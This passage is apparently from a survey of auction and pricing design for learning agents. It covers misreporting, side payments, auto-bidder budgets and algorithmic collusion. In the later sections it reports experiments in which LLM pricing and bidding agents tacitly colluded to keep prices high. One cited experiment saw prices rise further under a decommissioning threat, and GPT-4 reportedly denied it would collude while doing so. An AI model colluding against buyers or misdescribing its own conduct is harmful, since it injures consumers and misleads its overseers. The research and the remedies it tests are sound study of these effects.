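Kolumbus and Nisan attribute the contrast to the initial exploration, which they say leads to honest bidding if it lasts long enough. The time needed depends on how close to honest the bids must be. For example, if an agent has a value of 0.50 and its rival picks a random bid between 0 and 1, in whole cents, bidding 0 earns about 0.12 less per auction than bidding 0.50, but bidding 0.49 earns only about 0.00005 less. A short exploration is therefore enough to discourage very low bids, which reduce revenue the most, but removing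 the last few cents of underbidding takes far longer.

In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) put more weight on the changing values. They argue that the important factor is whether the ranking of the bidders changes. They keep values fixed because an advertiser's value may stay the same for a day or a week while auctions take place every second.

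With fixed values, they extend Kolumbus and Nisan's result from the second-price auction to all deterministic truthful auctions in which the winner makes a profit. They also show that learning rates matter. If the runner-up's agent doesn't learn faster than the winner's, it continues to bid below its value on average. If it learns much faster, it learns to bid its value in a second-price auction, because it gathers enough evidence before the winner stops making low bids. But nobody knows in advance which agent will be the runner-up. If bidders with similar prospects choose their learning rates before they know their values, underbidding persists at least half the time.

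Their remedy is to add randomness to the auction. They call a mechanism *strictly* truthful if every false bid does worse than the honest one, whereas in a second-price auction many false bids do equally well. For example, the seller could pick one of two bidders at random, draw a price between 0 and 1, and sell to that bidder if its bid is at least the price. A bidder with value v that bids b gains

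½(vb − b²/2)

on average, which is highest only at b = v. With a value of 0.5, an honest bid earns 0.0625 and a bid of 0.25 earns 0.0469, so even a bidder who would lose an ordinary auction learns from the results.

Aggarwal and colleagues show that using such a rule in a small share of auctions makes all mean-based agents' bids converge to their reported values. Principals then gain almost nothing by misreporting, and the seller earns nearly all the revenue that honest bidding would bring.

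Random sales reduce welfare because the item sometimes goes to the lower-value bidder or stays unsold. In the example, with honest bidders who value the item at 1 and 0.5, welfare averages 0.625 instead of 1. If the seller mixes random sales into every auction, its total revenue loss over T auctions grows roughly as T^(3/4). If it uses them only in an opening period and then switches to a second-price auction, the loss grows roughly as √T. Over a million auctions, the losses are about 31,600 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors. The seller must choose the switching time in advance, since bidders might otherwise try to influence it.

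With a learning rate of 0.001, the usual choice for a million auctions, the random rule would need about 150,000 auctions to reduce the weight of a bid of 0.25 to a tenth of that of a bid of 0.50. This might be acceptable in a large advertising market, but it would be too slow for a market with a few hundred sales.

For a single item with stable values and mean-based agents, a first-price auction is the simpler way to encourage honest reports. If the ranking of bidders changes often, a second-price auction may work as intended. But the agents' algorithm matters as much as the payment rule. Banchio and Skrzypacz found the reverse pattern with Q-learning agents, which kept prices low in first-price auctions and learned to bid honestly in second-price ones. All these models also assume that users have no budget limits. Users with limits could misreport those as well as the item's value.

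### Two advertising slots

First-price rules do not keep their advantage in every market. In a *generalised first-price auction* for two slots, the higher bidder gets the top slot, the other bidder gets the bottom one, and each pays their own bid per click. Kolumbus and Nisan study a case where the top slot brings one click, the bottom slot brings half a click, and both principals value a click at 1, so total welfare is 1.5.

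In the only Nash equilibrium, each bidder picks its bid at random between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of a bid of x or less is F(x) = x/(1 − x). A rival that bids x gets the top slot with probability F(x) and the bottom one otherwise, so it earns

½(1 − x)(1 + F(x)) = ½

whatever bid it picks in that range. The two bidders together earn 1, and the auctioneer gets the remaining 0.5, which is a third of the welfare.

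Agents using multiplicative weights instead raise their bids together in small steps, since each can take the top slot by bidding slightly more than the other. Once the bids reach about 0.5, the bottom slot at a price near zero becomes the better deal, so one agent drops its bid and the bids start rising again. With honest reports, each principal earns about 0.52.

The principals can do much better by misreporting. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, one principal reports the highest value it can and the other reports about 0.54. The agent with the low report competes only up to a bid of about 0.27, so the other agent usually gets the top slot cheaply, and the agent with the low report takes the bottom slot for almost nothing.

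| | Principals' gains | Auctioneer's share of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.50 and 0.50 | 33% |
| Learning agents, honest reports | 0.52 and 0.52 | 31% |
| Learning agents, meta-game equilibrium | 0.83 and 0.50 | 11% |

Each principal would rather be the one with the high report, but if both report more than about 3.3, the one with the higher report loses money, and the other may too. The principals can therefore keep 89% of the welfare only if they settle which of them reports low. The exact split could also easily change, because when one report is very high, the other principal earns about 0.50 whether it reports 0.54 or its true value of 1. If it reported its true value, the auctioneer's share would be about 20%.

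Kolumbus and Nisan proved the Nash equilibrium, but they calculated the learning agents' results from a formula that they could not derive, though it fits their simulations. Several algorithms gave similar results in the simulations. They also simulated a two-slot version of the generalised second-price auction, which search engines have used, and found underbidding much like that in the single-item case. They expect the revenue loss to be smaller in real advertising markets than in their simulations, because real markets have more bidders and the participants change from auction to auction, but they are not sure it would be small.

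### Payments between agents

Principals can also influence rival agents by paying them. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies a game in which each principal sets a rule in advance for how much its agent will pay the others after each round, based on everyone's bids. The agents know their principals' true values and learn from their earnings, including these payments.

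Suppose two principals value an item at 1 and 0.5 in a second-price auction. The first principal has its agent pay the other agent 0.01 whenever the first agent bids 1 and the other bids zero. It also commits to a large payment to the other agent if its own agent bids anything but 1, so its agent learns always to bid 1. The other agent can't win at a profit against that bid, so it learns to bid zero and collect the 0.01. The first principal wins the item at a price of zero and earns 0.99 after paying the other agent. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that such an arrangement is an approximate equilibrium with any number of bidders and any regret-minimising agents, provided that the two highest values differ.

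A first-price auction does not prevent such payments, but it preserves some revenue. With mean-based agents and the same two values, the first principal's best simple policy is to pay 0.25 whenever the other agent bids zero. The first principal then earns about 0.56 per auction instead of 0.50, and the second earns 0.25 instead of nothing. The average price falls from 0.50 to about 0.10. Welfare falls by 9% because the second agent now wins about 18% of auctions. With two bidders, every equilibrium with payments leaves both principals better off and the seller worse off than they would be without payments.

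The analysis shows which policies would be stable but not how principals would find them, and it assumes that policies stay fixed long enough for the agents to adapt. But to get their transactions processed first, trading bots on blockchains already make payments that depend on others' actions. A platform can block transfers through its own system, though not between outside accounts. It can also make the payments harder to enforce by keeping losing bids secret, since the payer has to check that its rival bid zero. Secrecy would help more in a first-price auction, because in a second-price auction with two bidders the price reveals the losing bid.

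## Auctions for agents that follow budgets and cost targets

Many advertisers give their agents a budget, or a target for the average cost of a sale, without saying what a click or a sale is worth to them. The agent, called an *auto-bidder*, then buys as much as it can within that limit. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) gives several reasons why this has become common. Bidding by hand is complicated, and the money value of a click is hard to determine. An advertiser can also see afterwards whether its agent met a target, whereas checking that the agent maximised profit would require knowing what other bids would have earned.

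Although these advertisers can't misreport a value, they can misreport a budget or a target, and second-price auctions can reward them for it. First-price auctions avoid this problem only if the agents bid in a restricted way.

### What an auto-bidder maximises

Suppose an advertiser competes for many *queries*, each of which is a search or page view with one advertising slot. Winning query q brings a value v(q), such as the expected number of sales, at a price p(q). The agent chooses which queries to win so as to

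maximise Σ v(q) subject to Σ p(q) ≤ B + T Σ v(q),

where the sums run over the queries it wins. An advertiser with a budget sets B and leaves T at zero, and an advertiser with a target cost sets T and leaves B at zero. With a T of 5, an agent that expects to win 100 sales may spend up to 500. It doesn't count unspent money as a gain, so it will pay 9 for one more sale if the average stays at or below 5.

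In a second-price auction, the rivals' bids set the prices an agent faces, so the agent does best by buying the queries with the most value per unit of price until it reaches its limit. It can do this by *uniform bidding*, or pacing, which means bidding μv(q) on every query with the same multiplier μ. If queries are large, the agent may lose a little, but never more than the value of two queries. In a first-price auction, uniform bidding can be wasteful because the agent pays its own bid even where a much lower one would have won.

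Budgets and cost targets protect an advertiser differently when its agent's estimates are wrong. If a faulty update doubles every estimated value, an agent with a budget should still buy the same queries, because their ranking by value per dollar is unchanged. An agent with a cost target may pay twice as much for each real sale until someone checks its estimates against actual sales. A budget limits the total loss, but an agent that overrates only some queries can still waste the whole budget on them.

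### Honesty about budgets and targets

Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, study a game with two stages. Advertisers report their limits, and then their agents reach an equilibrium across all the query auctions. An advertiser's payoff is the total value it wins, or minus infinity if its spending breaks its real limit. Let V(B′; B) be the payoff of an advertiser whose real budget is B and who reports B′. An auction is *auto-bidding incentive compatible* (AIC) if

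V(B; B) ≥ V(B′; B)

for all budgets B and B′ in every equilibrium of the two-stage game, and if the same holds for targets. As with misreported values, any gain from a false report has to come from the way the other agents respond.

Alimohammadi and colleagues show with an example that the second-price auction is not AIC. Two advertisers have budgets of 20 and 49 and compete for four queries, which they value as follows:

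| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

Each agent uses a single multiplier between 0 and 1, the range that *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) also uses for agents with budgets. If both advertisers report honestly, multipliers of 0.7 for advertiser 1 and 0.91 for advertiser 2 form an equilibrium. On queries 1 to 4, advertiser 1's agent bids 1.47, 28, 21 and 14, and advertiser 2's agent bids 0.91, 18.2, 22.75 and 91. Advertiser 1 wins queries 1 and 2, worth 42.1, for 19.11, and cannot afford another 22.75 for query 3. Advertiser 2 wins queries 3 and 4 for 35, and cannot afford another 28 for query 2.

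Suppose advertiser 1 reports a budget of 10. Multipliers of 1 and about 0.217 then form an equilibrium in which advertiser 1 wins queries 1, 2 and 3, worth 72.1 in total, and spends exactly 10. Advertiser 2 wins only query 4, for 20. Winning query 3 as well would cost it another 30, and the total of 50 would be just over its budget of 49.

The smaller budget helps because the agents can no longer settle on the earlier outcome, in which advertiser 1 wins queries 1 and 2 but loses query 3. Advertiser 1 could buy the first two queries with a budget of 10 only if advertiser 2's multiplier were below 0.48, and it would lose query 3 only if its own multiplier were below 0.4. But at such low prices advertiser 2 could afford query 2 as well, and its agent would take it.

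The gain is not guaranteed, because each report has more than one equilibrium:

| Advertiser 1's report | Multipliers | Queries it wins | Value | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (honest) | 0.7 and 0.91 | 1, 2 | 42.1 | 19.11 |
| 20 (honest) | 1 and 0.4 | 1, 2, 3 | 72.1 | 18.40 |
| 10 | 1 and 0.217 | 1, 2, 3 | 72.1 | 10 |
| Either | 0.49 and 1 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |

An honest report can lead to the same three queries, so the false report is better only when the honest one would have led to a worse equilibrium. Alimohammadi and colleagues describe the three-query outcome as the only one possible after a report of 10, but the outcome in the last row is also possible. Advertiser 1 would need 21 to add query 2, and advertiser 2 couldn't win query 1 without bidding more than its full value. The auction still fails the AIC test, which requires honesty to be best in every equilibrium.

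The example also depends on uniform bidding. If advertiser 2's agent could bid separately on each query, it would also buy query 1 for 1.47 in the first equilibrium.

### Which auctions pass the test

For their general results, Alimohammadi and colleagues use a model with a continuum of tiny queries, where uniform bidding is exactly optimal in any truthful auction. They prove that a truthful auction is not AIC if it has three properties:

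- it always sells the slot;
- it treats bidders symmetrically;
- it is scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying all bids by the same number doesn't change who wins.

The theorem covers randomised auctions as well as the second-price auction, and applies whenever at least two advertisers have budgets or at least two have targets. Advertisers can gain by misreporting for some combinations of values, but not all. The theorem does not cover the random-price sales described in the previous section because they sometimes leave the item unsold.

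First-price auctions also fail if agents can choose each bid freely. An agent that knows its rivals' bids slightly outbids them on each query it wants, so it pays roughly the second-highest bid. In the continuous model, first-price and second-price auctions then produce the same allocations and payments.

A first-price auction is AIC if every agent has to bid uniformly. To see the difference, suppose each query in the example is a batch of small, identical queries that the advertisers can split. If the advertisers report their true budgets, their multipliers are about 0.36 and 0.43, and advertiser 1 wins queries 1 and 2 and 45% of query 3, worth 55.7 in total. If advertiser 1 reports a budget of 10 instead, it wins only queries 1 and 2, worth 42.1.

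The proof takes two sets of multipliers that keep everyone within their limits and gives each agent the higher of its two. The limits still hold, because each agent bids the same as in the set its higher multiplier came from, while its rivals bid at least as much as they did there. It therefore wins no additional queries and pays the same price for the ones it keeps. So there is a highest feasible set of multipliers, and it is the only equilibrium. When one advertiser raises its budget, the old multipliers remain feasible, so no multiplier falls. The other advertisers have either spent their whole budgets or reached their maximum bids, so they can't win more at the higher prices. Only the advertiser that raised its budget can gain, so reporting a lower budget never wins an advertiser more.

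Advertisers can get around the restriction by splitting their campaigns. In the first-price example, advertiser 1 pays much more than necessary for queries 1 and 2 because it needs a high multiplier to compete for query 3. If it instead runs one campaign for queries 1 and 2 with a budget of 9.1 and another for query 3 with a budget of 10.9, then once all the agents have adjusted, it wins query 1, 91% of query 2 and 92% of query 3. These are worth about 66.2 instead of 55.7, for the same total spend of 20. Alimohammadi and colleagues warn of this incentive, which their model leaves out. A platform that relies on uniform bidding would have to apply one multiplier across all of an advertiser's campaigns and detect advertisers that open several accounts.

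### When misreporting stops paying

Without the restriction to uniform bids, advertisers can still do best by reporting honestly if their values are sufficiently aligned. With two advertisers, advertiser 1 wins the queries for which v₁/v₂ is at least r, the ratio of the second multiplier to the first. An advertiser gains nothing by misreporting its budget if r always falls as advertiser 1's share of the total budget rises. In Alimohammadi and colleagues' counterexample for first-price auctions, one pair of budgets is compatible with three different values of r.

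They give a sufficient condition for two advertisers who both have budgets or both have targets. Arrange the queries so that v₁/v₂ increases. Misreporting doesn't pay if this ratio rises at a constant or slowing rate and v₂ never falls along the way. Suppose the queries lie evenly between 0 and 1, advertiser 1 values query q at q, and advertiser 2 values every query at 1. Then

B₁/B₂ = 2(1 − r)/r.

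With equal budgets, r is 2/3, so advertiser 1 wins the top third of the queries. If advertiser 1 has twice the other's budget, r is 1/2 and it wins the top half. Each pair of budgets gives one threshold, and an advertiser always wins more queries if its own budget rises and the other's stays the same.

The four-query example violates the condition because advertiser 2's values fall from 100 to 1 as the ratio rises. Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that advertisers have little reason to misreport when competition is intense for every query. They expect many real markets to be like this, but their argument is theoretical. A platform could check its own data on advertisers' values before relying on that argument.

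### Advertisers who expect the worst or the best

Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, argue that AIC is too strict because it compares the worst outcome of an honest report with the best outcome of a false one. An auction can therefore fail even if no advertiser would sensibly prefer the false report. They propose two weaker requirements. *Risk-averse* compatibility means that the worst equilibrium after an honest report is at least as good as the worst after any false report. *Optimistic* compatibility compares the best equilibria instead.

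They prove that the second-price auction satisfies both when advertisers have target costs and their agents may bid separately on each query. If the agents bid uniformly, the proof covers only two advertisers. Another example from Alimohammadi and colleagues shows how this can hold even though AIC fails. Three queries are worth 40, 30 and 20 to advertiser 1 and 10, 13 and 100 to advertiser 2, and their real targets are 0.6 and 0.7. If advertiser 1 reports its target honestly, it may win nothing, query 1 alone (worth 40), or queries 1 and 2 (worth 70). If it reports 0.4, only the best and worst of these outcomes remain possible. An advertiser receiving 40 might therefore gain by lowering its reported target, but might also end up with nothing.

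In some of the equilibria behind Liaw and Zhu's proof for separate bids, the winner of a query bids so high that nobody can challenge it. This costs the winner nothing in a second-price auction as long as the rivals bid low. The proof shows that such outcomes are stable, but not that learning agents would reach them. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) cites work showing that agents may fail to converge even when an equilibrium exists. If bidders choose their multipliers strategically, there may be no equilibrium, according to *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026).

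Liaw and Zhu leave out advertisers that have only budgets. They assume that an advertiser with a target never bids less than the target times the query's value, but an advertiser with a budget may need to bid less. Without a lower limit on bids, an advertiser wins everything in its best equilibrium, while the others bid zero, and wins nothing in its worst. Neither outcome depends on the budget it reports, so both requirements hold, but this isn't useful evidence about honesty.

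### Preferences that a budget can't express

All these results assume that advertisers care only about the value they win within a limit. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2023) considers advertisers who also want to keep their money, and for whom each additional click may be worth less. The platform accepts only a budget and a maximum bid, so an advertiser may be unable to describe its preferences accurately and has to choose these settings strategically. The auction is first-price with uniform bidding, the combination that is AIC when advertisers care only about value.

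This combination no longer guarantees that advertisers who care about money will report honestly. Suppose two advertisers each have a budget of 0.5 and value their favourite item at 1 and the other's favourite at 0.5. If both report their budgets honestly, each wins its favourite and pays 0.5. Advertiser 2's agent bids only 0.25 on advertiser 1's favourite, however, so advertiser 1 could declare a budget of 0.25, win the same item and save 0.25. Advertiser 2 has a similar incentive, and Feng and colleagues prove that no pair of fixed budgets is stable.

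They therefore ask how efficient the market is when advertisers choose their settings strategically. They measure *liquid welfare*, the total amount that advertisers would be willing and able to pay for what they receive. In any equilibrium where advertisers choose fixed settings, liquid welfare is at least half of the maximum. If advertisers randomise or don't know each other's preferences, average liquid welfare is only guaranteed to be at least a quarter of the average maximum.

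The bound of one half is tight. Suppose advertiser 1 values an item at 100 but has a budget of 1, and advertiser 2 values it at 1 and has no budget limit. Giving 1% of the item to advertiser 1 and the rest to advertiser 2 would produce liquid welfare of 1.99. In equilibrium, advertiser 1 buys the whole item at a price of 1, so liquid welfare is only 1.

The guarantee holds because an advertiser can usually win more at a reasonable price by raising its budget. If a rival has a budget of 1, an advertiser needs 9 to win 90% of an item and 99 to win 99%, so winning more becomes very expensive only when it already has nearly all of the item. An advertiser that wins much less than it should must therefore face high prices, or it would raise its budget. The other advertisers pay those prices, and their payments count towards liquid welfare.

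This result requires the interface to accept budgets. It still holds if the interface accepts only budgets, but if it accepts only maximum bids, liquid welfare can fall to a share of its maximum that is inversely proportional to the number of advertisers. A maximum bid doesn't protect an advertiser from winning far more clicks than it expected and having to pay for all of them. In Feng and colleagues' model, a target cost works like a maximum bid, so a platform that offers targets should let advertisers set a budget too.

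## Keeping prices competitive when agents learn to coordinate

Principals can gain at a seller's expense by misreporting values or budgets, or by paying each other's agents. But agents can also reach prices that favour them all when nobody does either. Economists call this *tacit collusion*, or *algorithmic collusion* when learning software does it. It requires no agreement, and nobody has to program the agents to cooperate. It lowers prices when the agents are bidders and raises them when they are sellers.

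The usual benchmark is the competitive price, the equilibrium price if the participants met only once. Researchers often call an outcome collusive if it is better for the agents than this benchmark, regardless of what process produced the outcome.

### Q-learning bidders in the two auction formats

Banchio and Skrzypacz had two Q-learning agents bid against each other a million times for an item that both valued at 1. The allowed bids ran from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. After each auction, each agent updated its estimate for the bid it had just made and kept no other record of past auctions. The estimates started unrealistically high, so the agents tried many bids early on. They also experimented at random, but less often over time. In a single auction of either format, the only equilibrium is for both agents to bid 0.95.

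In 1,000 repetitions of the second-price auction, the agents settled on bids of 0.95. In the first-price auction, they settled on much lower bids, and the seller received 0.24 on average. These bids varied widely between repetitions, but within each repetition the agents nearly always bid the same amount. The same pattern appeared over 100 million auctions in which the agents kept experimenting at a constant rate, so it did not arise because they stopped experimenting too soon.

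### Why first-price bids come back down

Any agent that always faced a rival bid of 0.30 would learn to bid 0.35, so it is surprising that low bids last. They do so because the agents repeatedly leave them and return:

1. Both agents bid 0.30. Each wins half the auctions and earns 0.35 on average.
2. One agent experiments with 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65. Higher bids would also win but would earn less, so it stays one step above its rival.
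3. The other agent now earns nothing at 0.30, so its estimate for that bid falls and it tries others. When it reaches 0.35, the agents tie again, and each earns 0.325.
4. The agent that moved first still has an old estimate for 0.30, from the time when both agents bid 0.30. That bid now looks better than 0.35, so the agent tries it again. If the other agent also experiments with a lower bid around the same time, both discover that low bids pay, and the cycle starts again.

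In a second-price auction, an agent that values an item at 1 and faces a rival bid of 0.30 earns 0.70 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.90. It has no reason to stay just above its rival, so the next tie tends to occur at a much higher bid. Once both agents bid 0.95, an agent that experiments with a lower bid loses, and its rival has no reason to lower its own bid. In a first-price auction, the rival does have a reason to do so, because it can win at a lower price.

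Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations. The second-price auction's dominant strategy can't be the main reason for its competitive result. Agents also bid competitively when the winner paid a weighted average of the two bids, which leaves no dominant strategy, as long as most of the weight was on the lower bid. They did so less often as that weight fell. Restricting the agents' experiments to neighbouring bids changed little. When both agents started at 0.40, second-price bids climbed back to the competitive level and first-price bids stayed low. Artificially pushing the agents towards lower bids during experiments produced low bids in both formats, which supports the explanation above.

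The agents usually didn't reach the lowest bid, 0.05, though it would have been the most profitable for them. That bid almost never wins against a rival that is still bidding at random, so both agents tend to abandon it early. They found the lowest bids more often when they could also sit out by bidding below zero. A reserve price of 0.20 had a similar side effect, because agents could sit out by bidding below it. The reserve removed the lowest prices, but the agents still coordinated above it.

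### Telling bidders the minimum winning bid

A seller can weaken this cycle by telling each bidder, after the auction, the lowest bid that would have won. An agent can then work out what every possible bid would have earned and update its estimate for each one. While both agents bid 0.35, each learns that 0.30 would have lost, so the old estimate for 0.30 falls. Each also learns that 0.40 would have earned 0.60 instead of 0.325.

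With this change, Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price agents competed almost perfectly, with bids typically settling at about 0.90. They had no reason to bid higher, because a tie at 0.90 earns each agent 0.05, the same as an outright win at 0.95. Google started giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched Ad Manager's display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price.

Disclosing the information works only if agents use it to update their estimates. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that agents able to remember recent bids might instead use the information to coordinate, for example by taking turns to win. Disclosure also makes side payments between agents easier to enforce.

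Second-price auctions are especially suited to collusion in which agents take turns winning. The agent whose turn it is can bid 0.95 while the other bids 0.05, so the winner pays 0.05, and an agent that won out of turn would have to pay 0.95. Banchio and Skrzypacz calculate that, with 19 allowed bids and permanent competition after any breach, taking turns would be stable if agents gave the next auction at least about 3% of the weight of the current one. A first-price auction would require about 63%. Banchio and Skrzypacz's simple agents never found this scheme, but agents with memory might.

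### Why the two formats change places

Kolumbus and Nisan's multiplicative-weights agents produced the opposite ranking, with lower prices in second-price auctions. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways:

| | Kolumbus and Nisan | Banchio and Skrzypacz |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Multiplicative weights | Q-learning |
| Feedback after each auction | What every bid would have earned | What the agent's own bid earned |
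| Values | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Competitive price | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Average second-price result | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Average first-price result | About 0.50 | 0.24 |

Feedback accounts for most of the difference in first-price auctions. A multiplicative-weights agent updates its estimate for every bid after every auction, so it doesn't act on outdated estimates. Q-learning agents also bid competitively once they did the same. Some algorithms don't need the extra feedback. EXP3, for example, gives more weight to the results of bids it rarely makes, which lets it estimate how every bid would have done on average.

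The difference in second-price auctions probably comes from how much each agent values the item. With values of 1 and 0.5, the losing agent stops learning because it can't win at a profit. When both agents value the item at 1 and neither can bid more than 0.95, a losing agent can always win at a profit by bidding higher. A Q-learning agent with the lower value would also earn zero from every losing bid, so it too might fail to learn its best bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz did not test unequal values, which they called an important open question, so their result doesn't show that Q-learning solves the second-price problem.

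The way Q-learning treats future earnings matters more when agents have memory. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, discuss earlier experiments in which Q-learning sellers could base their prices on the previous round's prices. Such a seller can learn that a price cut leads to a period of low profits, and so avoid one. Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents could not learn this, because their update adds the same term for future earnings whatever the agent bid.

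A designer who can't see the agents' algorithms therefore can't assume that either format will keep prices competitive. For simple learning agents, the evidence best supports a first-price auction that reveals the minimum winning bid, since both kinds of agent bid competitively in it. The designer can also check the bids for signs of each problem. Repeated ties at low bids suggest the first-price cycle. In a second-price auction, the warning sign is a bidder that always loses and whose bids are scattered well below the value its principal reported. Regular alternation between winners suggests that agents are taking turns.

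### Language models that set prices

Q-learning agents need many thousands of rounds to learn, and a firm might not tolerate the losses along the way. Language models don't need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent knew its own cost, saw the prices, its sales and its profits for the last 100 periods, and wrote notes to itself for the next period. The agents couldn't communicate, and nobody told them how demand worked or that their rival was a computer program.

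Every agent's main instruction was to maximise its user's long-run profit. One version of the prompt then repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other added that charging less than the competitor usually sells more of the product. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times, with both firms using the same prompt.

With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged about 1.93. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The prompt about undercutting produced an average price of 1.69. The prompt about profitability produced significantly higher prices, some above the monopoly level, and total profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents with the profitability prompt also said that lower prices sell more, so the wording seems to have changed what they paid attention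 to rather than what they knew.

Prices may have been high partly because the agents were trying to avoid a price war. Agents with the profitability prompt wrote about this more often in their notes. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned past runs to an earlier period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and asked it for a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. When the sentence was about undercutting instead, they fell by 0.038. These effects are small compared with the monopoly markup of about 0.93, so trying to avoid a price war explains at most part of the high prices.

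The agents also tended to follow their rival's price changes. With the profitability prompt, a rival's price increase of 1 predicted an increase of about 0.10 in the agent's own price in the next period, compared with 0.02 for the other prompt. This pattern is consistent with rewarding high prices and punishing low ones, although an agent might also follow its rival without intending either.

The result held when Fish and colleagues reran the profitability prompt in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 on its high reasoning setting. The average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive level. They also told GPT-4 agents that earlier profits were preferable to later ones, which should make price cuts more attractive. This made almost no difference, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

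When one firm used the profitability prompt and the other used the undercutting prompt, both still charged more than the competitive price. The firm with the undercutting prompt earned more. A firm may therefore prefer an agent slightly more aggressive than its rival's, even if both firms would earn more with cautious agents.

### Language models in auctions

Fish and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in a first-price auction similar to Banchio and Skrzypacz's, with two bidders who had equal values. They ran 12 sessions of 300 auctions with each of two prompts. In one prompt, they reminded agents that lower winning bids bring higher profits, and in the other, that higher bids win more often.

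Agents with the prompt about winning bid close to their full value and each earned 0.6% of it per auction on average. Agents with the prompt about lower payments often bid well below their value and earned 11.5% each. The two bidders' gains and the seller's revenue add up to the item's value, so the seller received about 99% of that value with the first prompt and about 77% with the second.

Those agents were told the minimum winning bid after every auction. This disclosure had restored competition between simple Q-learning agents, but it was not enough for language models. Unlike the Q-learning agents, the language models could remember recent auctions and plan ahead, the abilities Banchio and Skrzypacz had warned about.

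Many markets have both active buyers and active sellers. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied a *double auction*, in which buyers submit bids and sellers submit asking prices. When a bid is at least as high as an ask, the buyer and seller trade at the average of the two. Five buyers valued each lot of metal at 100, and five sellers valued it at 80. Sellers exchanged messages in 10 sessions and did not in another 10. Each session lasted 30 rounds.

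When GPT-4.1 sellers could message each other, their asking prices became higher and more similar. The average trade price was 90.5 with messages and 87.7 without, but the margins of error overlapped. The sellers' total profit was lower with messages, at 451 compared with 613, also with wide margins of error. Messages clearly encouraged attempts to coordinate, but the experiment doesn't show that these attempts raised the sellers' profits over a whole session.

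Pressure from a principal had a larger effect. When a message from the firm's chief executive threatened to decommission agents that didn't maintain healthy profit margins, the average trade price rose to 96.3. Agrawal and colleagues treat 90, the midpoint between the two values, as the competitive price, but with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price between 80 and 100 would balance supply and demand. The average of 96.3 shows that sellers got most of the gains from trade, but it is weaker evidence of collusion than the prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments.

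### Markets with several different models

Copies of the same model may predict each other easily, so a designer might hope that a mixture of models would compete harder. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four sellers and inexpensive models from four providers. The study covered 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. The agents couldn't communicate.

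The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. If all four sellers charged the monopoly price, each would earn 0.20 per period. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 would earn 0.34 and leave each rival with 0.08, so each seller had a strong incentive to undercut.

When all four sellers used the same model, the results varied widely by model. Sellers using Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, those using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72%, and those using DeepSeek's Flash model captured 24%. Sellers using GPT-5 nano captured none of it because they raised prices above the monopoly level and lost too many customers, not because they competed. Their prices never settled.

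Mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Adding Gemini tended to raise collusion because it started with the highest prices and kept them high, while adding Claude tended to reduce collusion because it lowered its prices when its rivals did. Only the market with one seller of each type was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Requiring sellers to use different providers is therefore an unreliable remedy, at least for these small models, which ran with little or no reasoning.

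In mixed markets, Gemini raised the price, but DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The other models charged a few cents less than Gemini, and once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. A regulator that punished only the price leader would miss the sellers that profited most from the increase.

There is also some evidence from real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The stations' algorithms weren't language models, but the finding suggests algorithmic pricing can raise prices outside simulations.

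### Warnings, damages and added competitors

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies in the two-firm market that Fish and colleagues used. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, with only seven runs for each prompt and remedy.

| Remedy | Average price, profitability prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
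| Warning that somebody monitors the market | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Added competitor | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

The warning cut the high prices' excess over the competitive level by more than half, but prices in six of the seven runs with the profitability prompt stayed above that level. Lee describes another 2026 experiment, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which a ban written into the prompt did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. Asking the model isn't a substitute for enforcement either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it answered no.

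To apply expected damages, Garra reduced each firm's profit by the probability of detection multiplied by its accumulated overcharges. For example, a firm with a profit of 25, accumulated overcharges of 20 and a 10% chance of detection would be left with a profit of 23. The agents saw only the reduced profit and showed no clear sign of knowing why it had fallen. They still charged less, so the remedy doesn't depend on agents understanding or obeying a rule.

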